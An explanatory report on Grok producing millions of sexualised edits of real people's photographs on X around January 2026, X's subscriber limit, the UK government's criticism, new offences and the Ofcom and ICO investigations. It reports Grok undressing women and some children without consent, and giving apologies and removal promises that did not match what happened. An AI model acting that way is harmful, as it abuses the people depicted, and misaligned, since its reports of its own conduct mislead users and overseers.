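# X's restriction of Grok image generation to paying subscribers and the UK response, January 2026

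## What happened with Grok's images, and what did X restrict on 9 January 2026?

Grok is an AI chatbot developed by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, which at the time also owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. Grok's account on X, @Grok, answers users' questions and requests in public posts. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, large numbers of X users asked the account to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. The account complied and posted the results publicly. On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the account, a change that Downing Street called insulting to victims. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, had already contacted the company, and it opened an investigation on 12 January.

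### How the Grok account made images

To alter a photograph somebody had posted on X, a user replied to it, tagged the Grok account and described the change they wanted in one short sentence. Grok generated the altered version and posted it in the same thread.

People mostly called on Grok in replies to other people's posts. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all mentions of the account, including ordinary questions; at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images from the same days, requested by about 8,500 users. Only 6% showed a recognisable public figure, and the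 people in the others were probably ordinary X users or minor influencers.

Grok's output on X was public by default, as AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) points out, and it appeared where the subject's friends and followers were likely to see it. Other image generators usually return a picture to the person who asked for it, who then decides whether and where to publish it. Dedicated "nudifying" sites had existed for years, but they had no built-in audience.

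The people in the photographs could do little to stop this. One of them, a 23-year-old student, told Bloomberg that two strangers had used Grok to sexualise a picture of her with her boyfriend. She and her friends reported the images to X but never got a reply, according to the Bloomberg article, which The Star ran as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). A costume performer in the same article had posted a notice refusing consent and had blocked the Grok account, but neither worked.

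### From May 2025 to the surge

The practice was at least eight months old by then. In *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, Maiberg (2025) reported for the technology site 404 Media on 6 May 2025 that Grok would answer such requests with a picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had spotted it first. Gizmodo noted that month that Grok refused requests for full nudity. The trend seems to have caught on first among users in Kenya. Digital Camera World reported that Grok began to refuse similar requests after Maiberg's article, and it kept refusing them for a while.

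By December it no longer did so reliably. Requests to undress people grew through the month, and on 25 December Musk advertised a tool for editing pictures on X. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes an "Edit image" button that appeared on any picture, whoever had posted it, and did not notify the person whose picture it was. X's mobile app had offered a version of the tool by April, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), and the December change brought it to the website.

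This button, which many accounts of the episode treat as the cause, probably contributed by showing every X user that Grok could edit photographs. But it does not explain why the Grok account had started granting requests that it used to refuse, because the button and the public replies were separate routes to the same image tools. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, says only that Grok "apparently" began granting large numbers of these requests in late December.

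On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. The number of images from the Grok account then rose fourteenfold, from 311,762 in the nine days before those posts to more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The timing is consistent with Musk's posts driving the rise, but people were probably already asking for this kind of picture, since 53% of the images in Bouchaud's sample, which overlaps only the first two days of the surge, showed someone in minimal clothing. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

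### How many of the images were sexualised

Two large studies of Grok's output reached similar totals for all images, but their counts of sexualised images differ, mainly because they counted different things.

Conger and colleagues at the Times looked only for sexualised images of women. They ran 525,000 of the images posted between 1 and 7 January through two AI models, one to identify images containing women and the other to identify sexual images, and then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women. Applying that share to 4.4 million images gives about 1.8 million. This assumes that the images from 31 December and 8 January, which were outside the sample, were similar to those from the week between. The reporters called their estimate conservative.

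The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, cast a wider net. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that it reckoned Grok had produced over eleven days from 29 December, and used an AI tool to sort them. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts: 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, of which 101, or 0.5%, showed likely children. Scaled up, those shares become 3,002,712 and 23,338. (Multiplying by 4.6 million gives slightly less, so CCDH's unrounded total must have been nearer 4.62 million.)

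The method is not precise enough to support those last digits. With 20,000 images in the sample, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point either way. But the figure for children is based on only 101 pictures, so the usual margin of error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In each of those pictures, someone who looked under 18 was "sexualised" by the study's own definition. The figure is not a count of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a legal category that in the UK includes AI-made images, and CCDH's researchers took steps to avoid viewing such material.

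That definition matters more than the sampling. As quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it covers any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as sexual poses and sexual fluids. It includes men, so Musk's bikini picture would count. CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs. The study therefore does not show whether Grok edited a photograph or invented the picture, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the subject had agreed, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Some subjects had agreed, since by 9 January adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to benefit from the attention, according to Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal*.

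Nobody has counted the non-consensual intimate images, meaning sexual or intimate pictures of real people, genuine or AI-made, that someone creates or shares without the subject's consent. The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million both cover something broader. People rarely called on Grok under their own posts, so consensual images probably make up only a small part of either estimate, but that is an inference from Bouchaud's data and not a finding of the two studies.

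A third estimate was published earlier and was the most widely repeated. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed the Grok account's output for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or some 160,000 in the day. (Indicator mistakenly gives 6,700 as the total for the day.) Oh also put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%, well above the other estimates. If that share applies to the same 24 hours, Oh's data included about 7,900 images an hour, while the Times count averages some 20,000 an hour. The account may have posted less that day, but it is more likely that Oh collected only part of its output. In that case, the hourly figure is probably too low, and the 85% may not hold for everything the account posted.

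News outlets have reported Oh's comparison of Grok with other websites differently. Bloomberg wrote that the other top five sites "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour", and Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, a report for Fortune, used similar wording. TechSpot gave 79 an hour as the total for the five sites combined, and heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* reported almost 100 times as many images from Grok as on the five together. Bloomberg's sentence can be read in two ways. If the five sites produced 79 images an hour between them, Grok made about 85 times as many as all of them. If each site averaged 79, they produced 395 in total and Grok made about 17 times as many. The second reading is more natural and safer to repeat. On either reading, Grok, a general-purpose chatbot,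 produced far more of these images than the specialist sites.

### What the subscriber limit covered

Grok's image features on X had been free, with a daily cap, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The subscriber limit ended free access through one route, requests to the Grok account. Users without a subscription who asked the account for a picture now got a standard reply: "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers." The reply also invited them to subscribe, at a price of $8 a month according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*. Subscribers could use the features as before, and the pictures they requested remained visible to everyone on X.

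Sources disagree by a day about when the restriction began. Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January, while AI Forensics and The Independent date it to 9 January. Time zones explain most of the difference, and 9 January is the right date for readers in Britain. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* (2026) puts the change on Thursday night, 8 January in the United States. Figueiredo (2026) had reported it in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* by 09:58 GMT on Friday 9 January.

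Nolan wrote that day that the vast majority of users could no longer access the feature. That was true only of requests to the Grok account. There were four main ways to use Grok's image tools, and the limit blocked non-paying users from only this one.

| Entrance | Open to free users after the limit? |
|---|---|
| Asking the Grok account in a public post | No |
| The "Edit image" button on X | Yes |
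| The Grok tab on X, a private chat window inside the website and app | Yes |
| Standalone Grok, the separate website and mobile app | Yes |

Reporters found within hours that the restriction did not cover the "Edit image" button. The Verge used it to get pictures without paying, on both desktop and mobile, Tech Brew reported. The Grok account no longer published images on free users' behalf, but NewsNation found that those users could still edit a picture inside X and then post the result themselves.

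In the week after the limit, Gizmodo reached the image generator in the Grok tab with a free account, on both the website and the app, and credited The Verge with pointing out the opening first. The tab was very likely open throughout, since X had no obvious reason to close it on the 9th and reopen it within the week. The evidence is clearest for standalone Grok. Bloomberg and NewsNation both reported on 9 January that it still made images for people without a subscription. It is separate from X and does not post there automatically, so its images lacked an instant audience. But it was also more permissive, and since August 2025 had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content, including full nudity.

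The limit changed who could publicly ask the Grok account for images but set no new rule about what it would produce. Five days later, X announced a block on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

### What the companies said

X gave no public reason for the subscriber limit at the time. Daily Dot noted that the company had neither confirmed nor denied a link with the abusive images. When Fortune asked, a representative of X said the company was "looking into" the new restrictions, and xAI's press address sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies", as it did to other news organisations. Reporters suggested that the change might make users easier to trace, because subscribers have given their names and card details, though Nolan qualified this with the word "theoretically".

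On 3 January, before the limit, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's Safety account repeated this warning the next day, adding that X removes illegal content including CSAM, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with governments and police where necessary. X blamed the users making the requests and did not explain why Grok had carried them out. Indicator observed that the Safety account's warning concentrated on CSAM, although AI-made intimate images of adults are also illegal in many countries. Indicator also counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which Musk celebrated Grok's users and features. On 14 January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That denial did not address most of the pictures of children that researchers had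 described, which showed them in swimwear or other scant clothing.

Much of what the public took for a company response was text that Grok had generated. On 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. A few days later it wrote that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, correctly attributes that sentence to Grok, but The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* presents it as an acknowledgement by xAI. A chatbot produces an apology because a user's message calls for one, so the statement is not evidence that anyone at xAI had identified or fixed anything. Bloomberg's reporters found that Grok often apologised to people who complained and told them it would remove the pictures, but that in many cases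 the pictures stayed up and Grok went on making new ones.

The notice about paying subscribers also came from the Grok account, which is one reason users got so little explanation for the limit. They learned from it only that they could pay. The notice had fixed wording and free users did lose access, which indicates that someone at the company had switched on a setting.

Neither X nor xAI appears to have publicly explained what went wrong, especially why refusals that had worked after May 2025 had stopped working by December. Two weeks after the limit, both companies had still not answered The New York Times's questions. The closest thing to an explanation is a CNN report, relayed by Indicator, that the surge followed a meeting at which Musk complained about the restrictions on Grok's image and video tools. It is not publicly known whether anyone loosened those restrictions as a result.

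## Why did the UK government call the restriction insulting?

The government objected that X had kept a tool that could make unlawful images and was now charging for it. A Downing Street spokesperson called the restriction "insulting" on 9 January. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called it "an insult" the same day and "insulting to victims" in the House of Commons on 12 January. Prime Minister Keir Starmer also condemned it, but in different words.

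### Who said what

Starmer first spoke about the images before X limited Grok's image generation to subscribers. That week the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, had reported finding criminal imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with Grok. In a radio interview on Thursday 8 January, quoted in Black Country Radio's *'Get a grip' on Grok, Starmer tells X*, Starmer called the material "disgusting" and "unlawful" and said "I've asked for all options to be on the table". CBS News' *U.K. says ban on Elon Musk's X platform "on the table"* took this to include a ban on X. On 9 January, an unnamed source in Starmer's office similarly said that "nothing is off the table".

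X introduced the limit overnight. On Friday morning the prime minister's spokesperson told reporters that it was "not a solution" and was "insulting to victims of misogyny and sexual violence". According to TechSpot, the spokesperson added that the limit proved "X can move swiftly when it wants to do so". Gilmour (2026), in *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users*, a report for the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood, quotes the spokesperson as saying that the limit "simply turns" a feature that can create unlawful images "into a premium service". The spokesperson also said that any other media company with unlawful images on billboards in town centres would take them down immediately "or face public backlash".

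In a statement that day from her department, DSIT (*Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*, 2026), Kendall said it was "an insult and totally unacceptable for Grok to still allow this" for people willing to pay. She wanted an update from Ofcom in "days not weeks" and promised the government's full support if the regulator decided to use its power to seek a block on the service.

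Three days later, Kendall again accused X of insulting victims, telling MPs that "it is monetising abuse" (*Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). The version on the government's website omits a party-political passage that appears in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, and in Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026). In that passage, Kendall told opposition MPs to back the government's action under the Online Safety Act or side with people who found such images acceptable. She also attacked Reform UK for wanting to repeal the Act.

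Starmer said that evening, "If you profit from harm and abuse, you lose the right to self regulate," as Cobham reported in *UK Grok ban live*. At Prime Minister's Questions on 14 January, he called X's decision to make the tool a premium service "horrific", according to V2 Radio's *UK 'won't back down' in row with Elon Musk's X* (2026). He also said he had heard that morning that X was acting to comply fully with UK law. X announced the content block the same day. Kendall welcomed the new measures but said Ofcom still had to establish the facts, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*.

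### How well the criticism holds up

Downing Street was right on its main point, since subscribers could still request the same images as before. Henry Ajder, a UK-based deepfakes expert, told Nolan that the change put no "meaningful limitations" on the model. Heise's *British government on handling Musk's AI Grok* quotes a European Commission spokesperson making the same objection: "Paid membership or unpaid membership, we don't want to see such images." Charging for the tool also could not meet the standard that Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, later gave Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026): no service should allow people to create or distribute non-consensual intimate images.

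The financial argument is weaker. "Premium service" and "monetising abuse" both imply that X was making money from the change. It may have been, since X turned free users away with a notice inviting them to subscribe, but neither Kendall nor the spokesperson gave evidence of new revenue. X had only withdrawn free access to one route to its existing tools, without adding a paid product, and other routes stayed free. "Premium service" therefore overstated how much X was charging for and made the remaining problem seem smaller than it was.

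The word "unlawful" is also open to question. On 9 January it was already a crime to share, or threaten to share, a non-consensual intimate image of an adult, and Kendall told MPs that this included pictures of people in their underwear. It was not yet a crime to create one. This mattered less for the Grok account than for private tools, because the account published whatever it made. But some of the pictures probably fell outside the legal definition of an intimate image. Julia Lopez, the Conservative shadow technology secretary, told the Commons that some of the imagery "sits in a legal grey area" and that plenty of it was degrading without being criminal. Kendall had called the images illegal without that qualification. The spokesperson's wording was safer, since a feature can allow people to create unlawful images even if many of its images are lawful.

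The argument that X's speed shows it could have acted sooner is sound, within limits. Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January, Starmer spoke on the Thursday, and X imposed the limit that night. X could evidently cut off free users' public requests very quickly once it chose to, and could have done so when the surge began on 31 December. That does not prove it could have built a reliable filter as fast, because closing a feature to some accounts is easier than getting a model to recognise which edits to refuse. But Grok had refused many such requests for a time in 2025, and X announced the content block only five days after the limit, which is better evidence that it could have.

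Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, drew a different conclusion from the timing, telling the Commons that X had "blinked" because it feared sanctions and that Ofcom should now increase the pressure in stages. This is plausible, but X had the European Commission to consider as well as the British threats. The Commission had ordered it on the Thursday to preserve its documents about Grok.

The billboard comparison fits the Grok account better than it fits most of social media. The pictures were on public display, and the limit did not affect those already posted. But a billboard company has relatively few posters and can check each one before it goes up, whereas the account posted millions of images in little more than a week. The comparison also understates X's responsibility, because billboard companies mostly display other people's designs, while Grok made these images itself. Sharing intimate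 images without consent is a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, so platforms must take proactive steps to stop the content from appearing at all, as well as remove it promptly.

### What Refuge said

Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, made much the same case as Kendall but conceded more to X. Emma Pickering, who leads the charity's work on technology-facilitated abuse and economic empowerment, said that AI-generated image abuse was growing at an unprecedented rate and that perpetrators had "weaponised" Grok against women. She said the decision to restrict image generation to subscribers was "not only inadequate – it represents the monetisation of abuse".

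Pickering conceded that limiting the tool to paying users "may marginally reduce volume and improve traceability", but said the abuse had not stopped and had "simply been placed behind a paywall, allowing X to profit from harm". Pickering also said that the response had come far too late, after a disturbing number of images had circulated, and that traceability was little comfort while conviction rates for intimate image abuse "remain woefully low".

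Pickering also said that real people driven by entrenched misogyny had caused the surge, and that letting technology companies police themselves harms women and girls. Ofcom had published guidance on violence against women and girls the year before, but it was not legally binding. In her statement of 9 January, Kendall had relied on this guidance and warned that she was "prepared to go further" if platforms ignored it. The government had promised in December to halve violence against women and girls by 2034. Pickering said that it could not do this without tackling abuse carried out through technology, and called for stronger regulation and "meaningful consequences" for Grok and other companies that fail to act.

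### Replies from Musk, Washington and Westminster

Musk responded on the weekend of 10–11 January that the UK government "wants any excuse for censorship", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Starmer threatens to control Grok*. Kendall told MPs on 12 January that this was not about restricting free speech, and that abuse drove women off platforms where they would otherwise speak. Musk's charge is a weak reply to the criticism of the subscriber limit, because that criticism concerned sexual images of people who had not agreed to them. It is a stronger objection to blocking X, which would also cut British users off from everything lawful on the site.

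The threat of American sanctions was also about a possible block of X. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote on 8 January, before the limit took effect, that if Starmer succeeded in banning X she would pursue legislation to sanction "not only Starmer, but Britain as a whole". Her threat was conditional and was not US government policy. Republicans also disagreed about the images. On 7 January, Senator Ted Cruz had called many of them "unacceptable" and a clear violation of the Take It Down Act, a US law he had sponsored against non-consensual intimate images. He wanted guardrails but said he was encouraged by the steps X had taken to remove unlawful images.

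In the Commons, Lopez asked whether Kendall had received advice on how the US might retaliate. Kendall did not answer directly but pointed out that President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act.

Lopez was also the most prominent British opponent of a ban in the debate. She supported action by Ofcom and a ban on nudification tools, and described the paywall as a way to identify abusers by their names and bank details. But she said that blocking a site with 21 million monthly users in the UK would be "extraordinarily serious", and that no government had proposed blocking TikTok, Google or Facebook outright, although criminals often misused those too. Kendall replied that the Conservatives had voted for the power to block sites when in government. Outside Parliament, *Starmer's team could ban Musk's X* (2026), a column in The Spectator Australia, suggested there was "a degree of convenience"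 in some of the criticism of X.

Many of the other MPs who spoke wanted the government to do more. The Liberal Democrats wanted Ofcom to restrict access immediately and called for a criminal investigation into X, and several Labour members asked why the government was still posting there. Kendall said that 19 million people in Britain were on X and that more than a quarter of them used it as their main source of news.

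### The creation offence and the ban on nudification tools

Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* had already made it a crime to create a non-consensual intimate image of an adult, or to ask for one, but ministers had not yet brought it into force. Kendall promised on 9 January to do so "in the coming weeks" and told the Commons on 12 January that it would happen "this week". *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, repeated this timing, but the official record shows that the section came into force on 6 February 2026. Kendall may have been referring to the regulations that set the date, which ministers probably made that week. New criminal offences do not normally apply to earlier conduct, so people who created images of adults during the January surge did not commit this offence, though they may have broken the law on sharing.

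The government's argument about speed could therefore also be made against the government. The offence had been on the statute book since the previous summer, and Wiggin noted complaints that ministers were delaying. The online safety charity SWGfL welcomed the decision but argued in *Grok Was Not an Accident* that members of the House of Lords had repeatedly predicted this harm.

The offence is now in force in England and Wales. It applies to anyone who intentionally creates a realistic intimate image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. Asking for such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it. An edit that reveals nothing intimate beyond what the original photograph showed does not count as creating an intimate image, and defendants have a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse. Only magistrates' courts can try these offences, and the maximum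 sentence is six months in prison, or 51 weeks once a separate sentencing provision takes effect. Scotland has consulted on similar offences, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026).

The law may be hard to enforce. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that several police investigations into Grok images have stalled because officers could not identify suspects, get information from X or pursue people abroad. However, it is a contributed article that relies on the outlet's earlier reporting.

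Kendall also promised to make creation a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, as sharing already was. On 23 February, ministers tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to do this, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). The bill became law on 29 April, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, so platforms may not yet have the new duty.

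The government had already announced the ban on nudification tools in its December strategy on violence against women and girls, so the ban was not a response to the subscriber limit. In January Kendall wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, that the ban would cover only apps whose sole purpose was to make fake nude images without consent. According to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026), Onwurah warned that this might leave out Grok because it has many uses.

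The clause ministers tabled in February was broader. Hanson and Levitt wrote that it would capture apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not people used them for consensual images. The clause is now section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force in England and Wales since 29 June 2026. It is a crime to make or supply a tool that a reasonable person would consider to be for use in generating intimate images of people, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. Directors and managers are personally liable if they consent to or connive in the offence. The Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

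It is unclear whether the ban covers Grok. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would see a general-purpose chatbot as a tool supplied for that use. A case against an American company might also depend on where the supply took place. A company has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. The subscriber limit alone would probably not have qualified, because X could also have restricted what Grok produced.

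## What has Ofcom done, and what has it found?

Ofcom has not yet decided whether X broke the law over Grok's images. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026, and its case page still listed the case as open on 2 December. The only fault it has reported so far concerns age checks on pornography. That fault had no direct link to the reports about Grok, and X has corrected it. Ofcom has concluded that the Online Safety Act does not allow it to investigate illegal images that people make with standalone Grok.

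### From first contact to formal investigation

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X replied by the deadline, according to Ofcom's (2026) statement announcing the investigation, but the reply is not public. Ofcom refused a request for records of the contact because the law prohibits it from disclosing what it learns about a business in this work unless the business consents (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether X's reply included the subscriber limit, which X had introduced the night before the deadline.

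Ofcom opened an investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X, on Monday 12 January, after what it called an expedited assessment of the evidence. X announced the content block on 14 January. The next day, Ofcom called the new measures "a welcome development" but kept the case open, saying it still wanted to know "what went wrong and what's being done to fix it".

The following week Ofcom sent X the first of several legally binding requests for information. Companies must answer these accurately, completely and on time, and Ofcom can fine those that do not. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it was still gathering and analysing evidence. The next day, in its reply to the information request it had received, Ofcom confirmed that it had not issued a contravention notice to X or xAI, and had not penalised X over its risk assessment.

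Little more about the case became public until October. In May, X gave Ofcom commitments on illegal hate and terror content, but these were separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned the whole technology industry that companies had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes, but this was not a step in the case against X.

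### The duties under investigation

Platforms must decide which posts are illegal. Ofcom judges whether they took appropriate steps to protect people, but does not rule on individual pictures. The table lists, in plain words, the duties set out in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) and in its January announcement.

| Duty | What X has to do | Still under investigation? |
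|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of illegal content | Work out how likely people in the UK are to see it, and reassess before any significant change to the service | Yes |
| Prevent illegal content | Take proportionate measures to stop people encountering "priority" illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM | Yes |
| Remove it quickly | Minimise the time it stays up, and take it down swiftly once aware of it | Yes |
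| Handle reports and complaints | Make reporting easy and act on complaints | Yes for illegal content; no for content harmful to children |
| Consider privacy | Have regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law | Yes |
| Protect children | Assess the risks to children, and use highly effective age checks to keep pornography from them | No, since 14 October |

The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and the duties to protect children in July 2025, so both applied during the surge.

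The risk assessment may be the easiest of these to test, because it depends on what X wrote down and when. Ofcom can check whether X reassessed the risks before it added the "Edit image" button to its website in December, and before the Grok account began granting requests it had earlier refused. Both look like significant changes to the service, though Ofcom has not said whether it agrees. If X did not reassess the risks, Ofcom could find a breach without establishing how many of the images were illegal.

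Prevention is harder to judge because the Act requires only proportionate measures. Grok's earlier refusals would make it hard for X to argue that it had no practical measures available. On removal, the student told Bloomberg that X never answered her reports. Ofcom would look for that kind of failure, but one person's experience does not show that the whole system was inadequate.

The subscriber limit could not satisfy these duties by itself, because it restricted who could request an image, while the duties concern what people in the UK may see and how X manages that risk. Subscribers' images were still public, as were those already posted. X could reasonably argue that the limit was one proportionate measure among several, since it cut off most of the people making requests. But Ofcom is investigating whether X "has failed" in its duties as well as whether it "is failing", so even a perfect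 fix on 9 January would not have excused the previous nine days, and the content block would not excuse any earlier failures either.

### What Ofcom dropped in October

On 14 October Ofcom reported that accounts that had not been age-checked had been able to access some pornography behind X's age gates, but only under specific conditions. When Ofcom raised the problem, X immediately changed its system so that the age gates consistently restrict these accounts.

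Ofcom then stopped assessing whether X had complied with its duties to assess risks to children, to protect them from harmful content, and to handle reports and complaints about such content. It said it might return to these questions if new information came to light. X has fixed a fault that Ofcom identified, but Ofcom has made no finding on whether X breached any of these duties.

These duties concern what children can see on X. Ofcom is still investigating sexualised images of children that may amount to CSAM, because CSAM is illegal content whoever sees it. But it is no longer assessing whether children could see pornographic images that Grok made of adults, which was one of its concerns when it opened the case.

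Ofcom said the narrower focus would help it progress the case in a "timely and efficient" way. The choice is reasonable, since most of the harm reported in January falls under the illegal content duties. Ofcom also promised a further update "later this year", but none had appeared on the case page by 2 December. The case timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, also ends with the October announcement.

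### The remaining steps and the possible penalties

Ofcom is still gathering evidence, the first stage of its investigation. If it decides it has reasonable grounds to believe X broke the Act, it will issue a provisional notice of contravention, setting out its views and the evidence behind them. X can then respond in full before Ofcom makes a final decision.

If that decision goes against X, Ofcom can order it to take specific steps to comply with the law or remedy the harm. It can also fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying revenue is broadly what a company earns worldwide from the services that the Act regulates. X almost certainly has more than £180 million of such revenue, so its maximum fine would be the 10% figure.

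Ofcom cannot block a site itself, but in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance it can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw their services, or internet providers to block access in the UK, but only where this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Ofcom said in February that the law set "a high bar" and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because they could affect freedom of expression.

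Ofcom could obtain an order to block X only if X were still breaking the Act when Ofcom went to court. If X's later changes brought it into line with the Act, Ofcom could still fine it for what happened in January but could not obtain the ban that ministers and their critics argued over that month.

### The gap around standalone Grok

The Act regulates three kinds of service: those where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. X is in the first group, and the Grok account posts its images where other users can see them. The Act does not cover a chatbot that communicates only with its user, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography.

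The Online Safety Act partly covers standalone Grok. Grok's provider is xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX and changed its name. In February, Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI under the rules that require services publishing pornography to use age checks to keep children out. Those rules do not require a provider to stop people making non-consensual intimate images. Ofcom had already fined an AI nudification site under the Act for lacking robust age checks.

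The duties on illegal content apply to a chatbot's output only if users share it with each other or encounter it through search. Ofcom therefore said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok. Someone could make an illegal image there in private without xAI breaching those duties, but X's duties would apply if that person posted the image on X. The new offence of creating such images applies to the person who makes them and gives Ofcom no power over the chatbot's provider.

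The government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole", according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. It did so by adding section 216A to the Online Safety Act through the Crime and Policing Act. The section lets the technology secretary impose duties on chatbots through regulations, which Parliament must approve, but imposes none itself. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says the regulations could require chatbot providers to tackle illegal AI-generated content, let Ofcom enforce the rules, and cover foreign services that pose a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. They could also exempt some kinds of service.

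Ministers argued that they needed to consult and gather evidence before settling the details, and that a power to make regulations would save them from waiting for another suitable bill. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, objects that the "very broad power is not matched by substance". Her reasons were that the amendment left action to the minister's discretion, did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, worried that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he considered already too prescriptive.

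Kidron was right that the power might change nothing. In May, Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) still described the regulations as ones the government was expected to make, and the gap around standalone Grok will remain until they take effect. Even then, the power would not cover degrading but lawful pictures, the "grey area" that Julia Lopez had raised in the Commons. In April, MPs also rejected a proposal to make it a crime to develop a harmful chatbot (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

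The Crime and Policing Act also requires platforms such as X to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a notification and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) adds that individuals can be criminally liable for failures to comply. These rules came too late to apply to X's conduct in January.

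### The Information Commissioner's investigation

Data protection law may cover some conduct that Ofcom cannot act on. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened formal investigations into X and xAI. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok (ICO, 2026). The investigations cover Grok's development as well as its use, so they do not depend on anyone sharing an image with other users. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

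When the Commissioner's office opened the cases, it had reached no view on whether either company had broken the law. It mentioned them again in an October statement about AI and data protection but announced no outcome (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

### Is Ofcom too slow?

In November 2025, before the surge, more than 30 MPs and peers wrote to Ofcom's chief executive urging an investigation into whether X was complying with the Act, according to Crowther's PoliticsHome report, *Ofcom launches formal investigation*. On the day the Grok investigation opened, Liz Kendall said that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay", as quoted in Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*.

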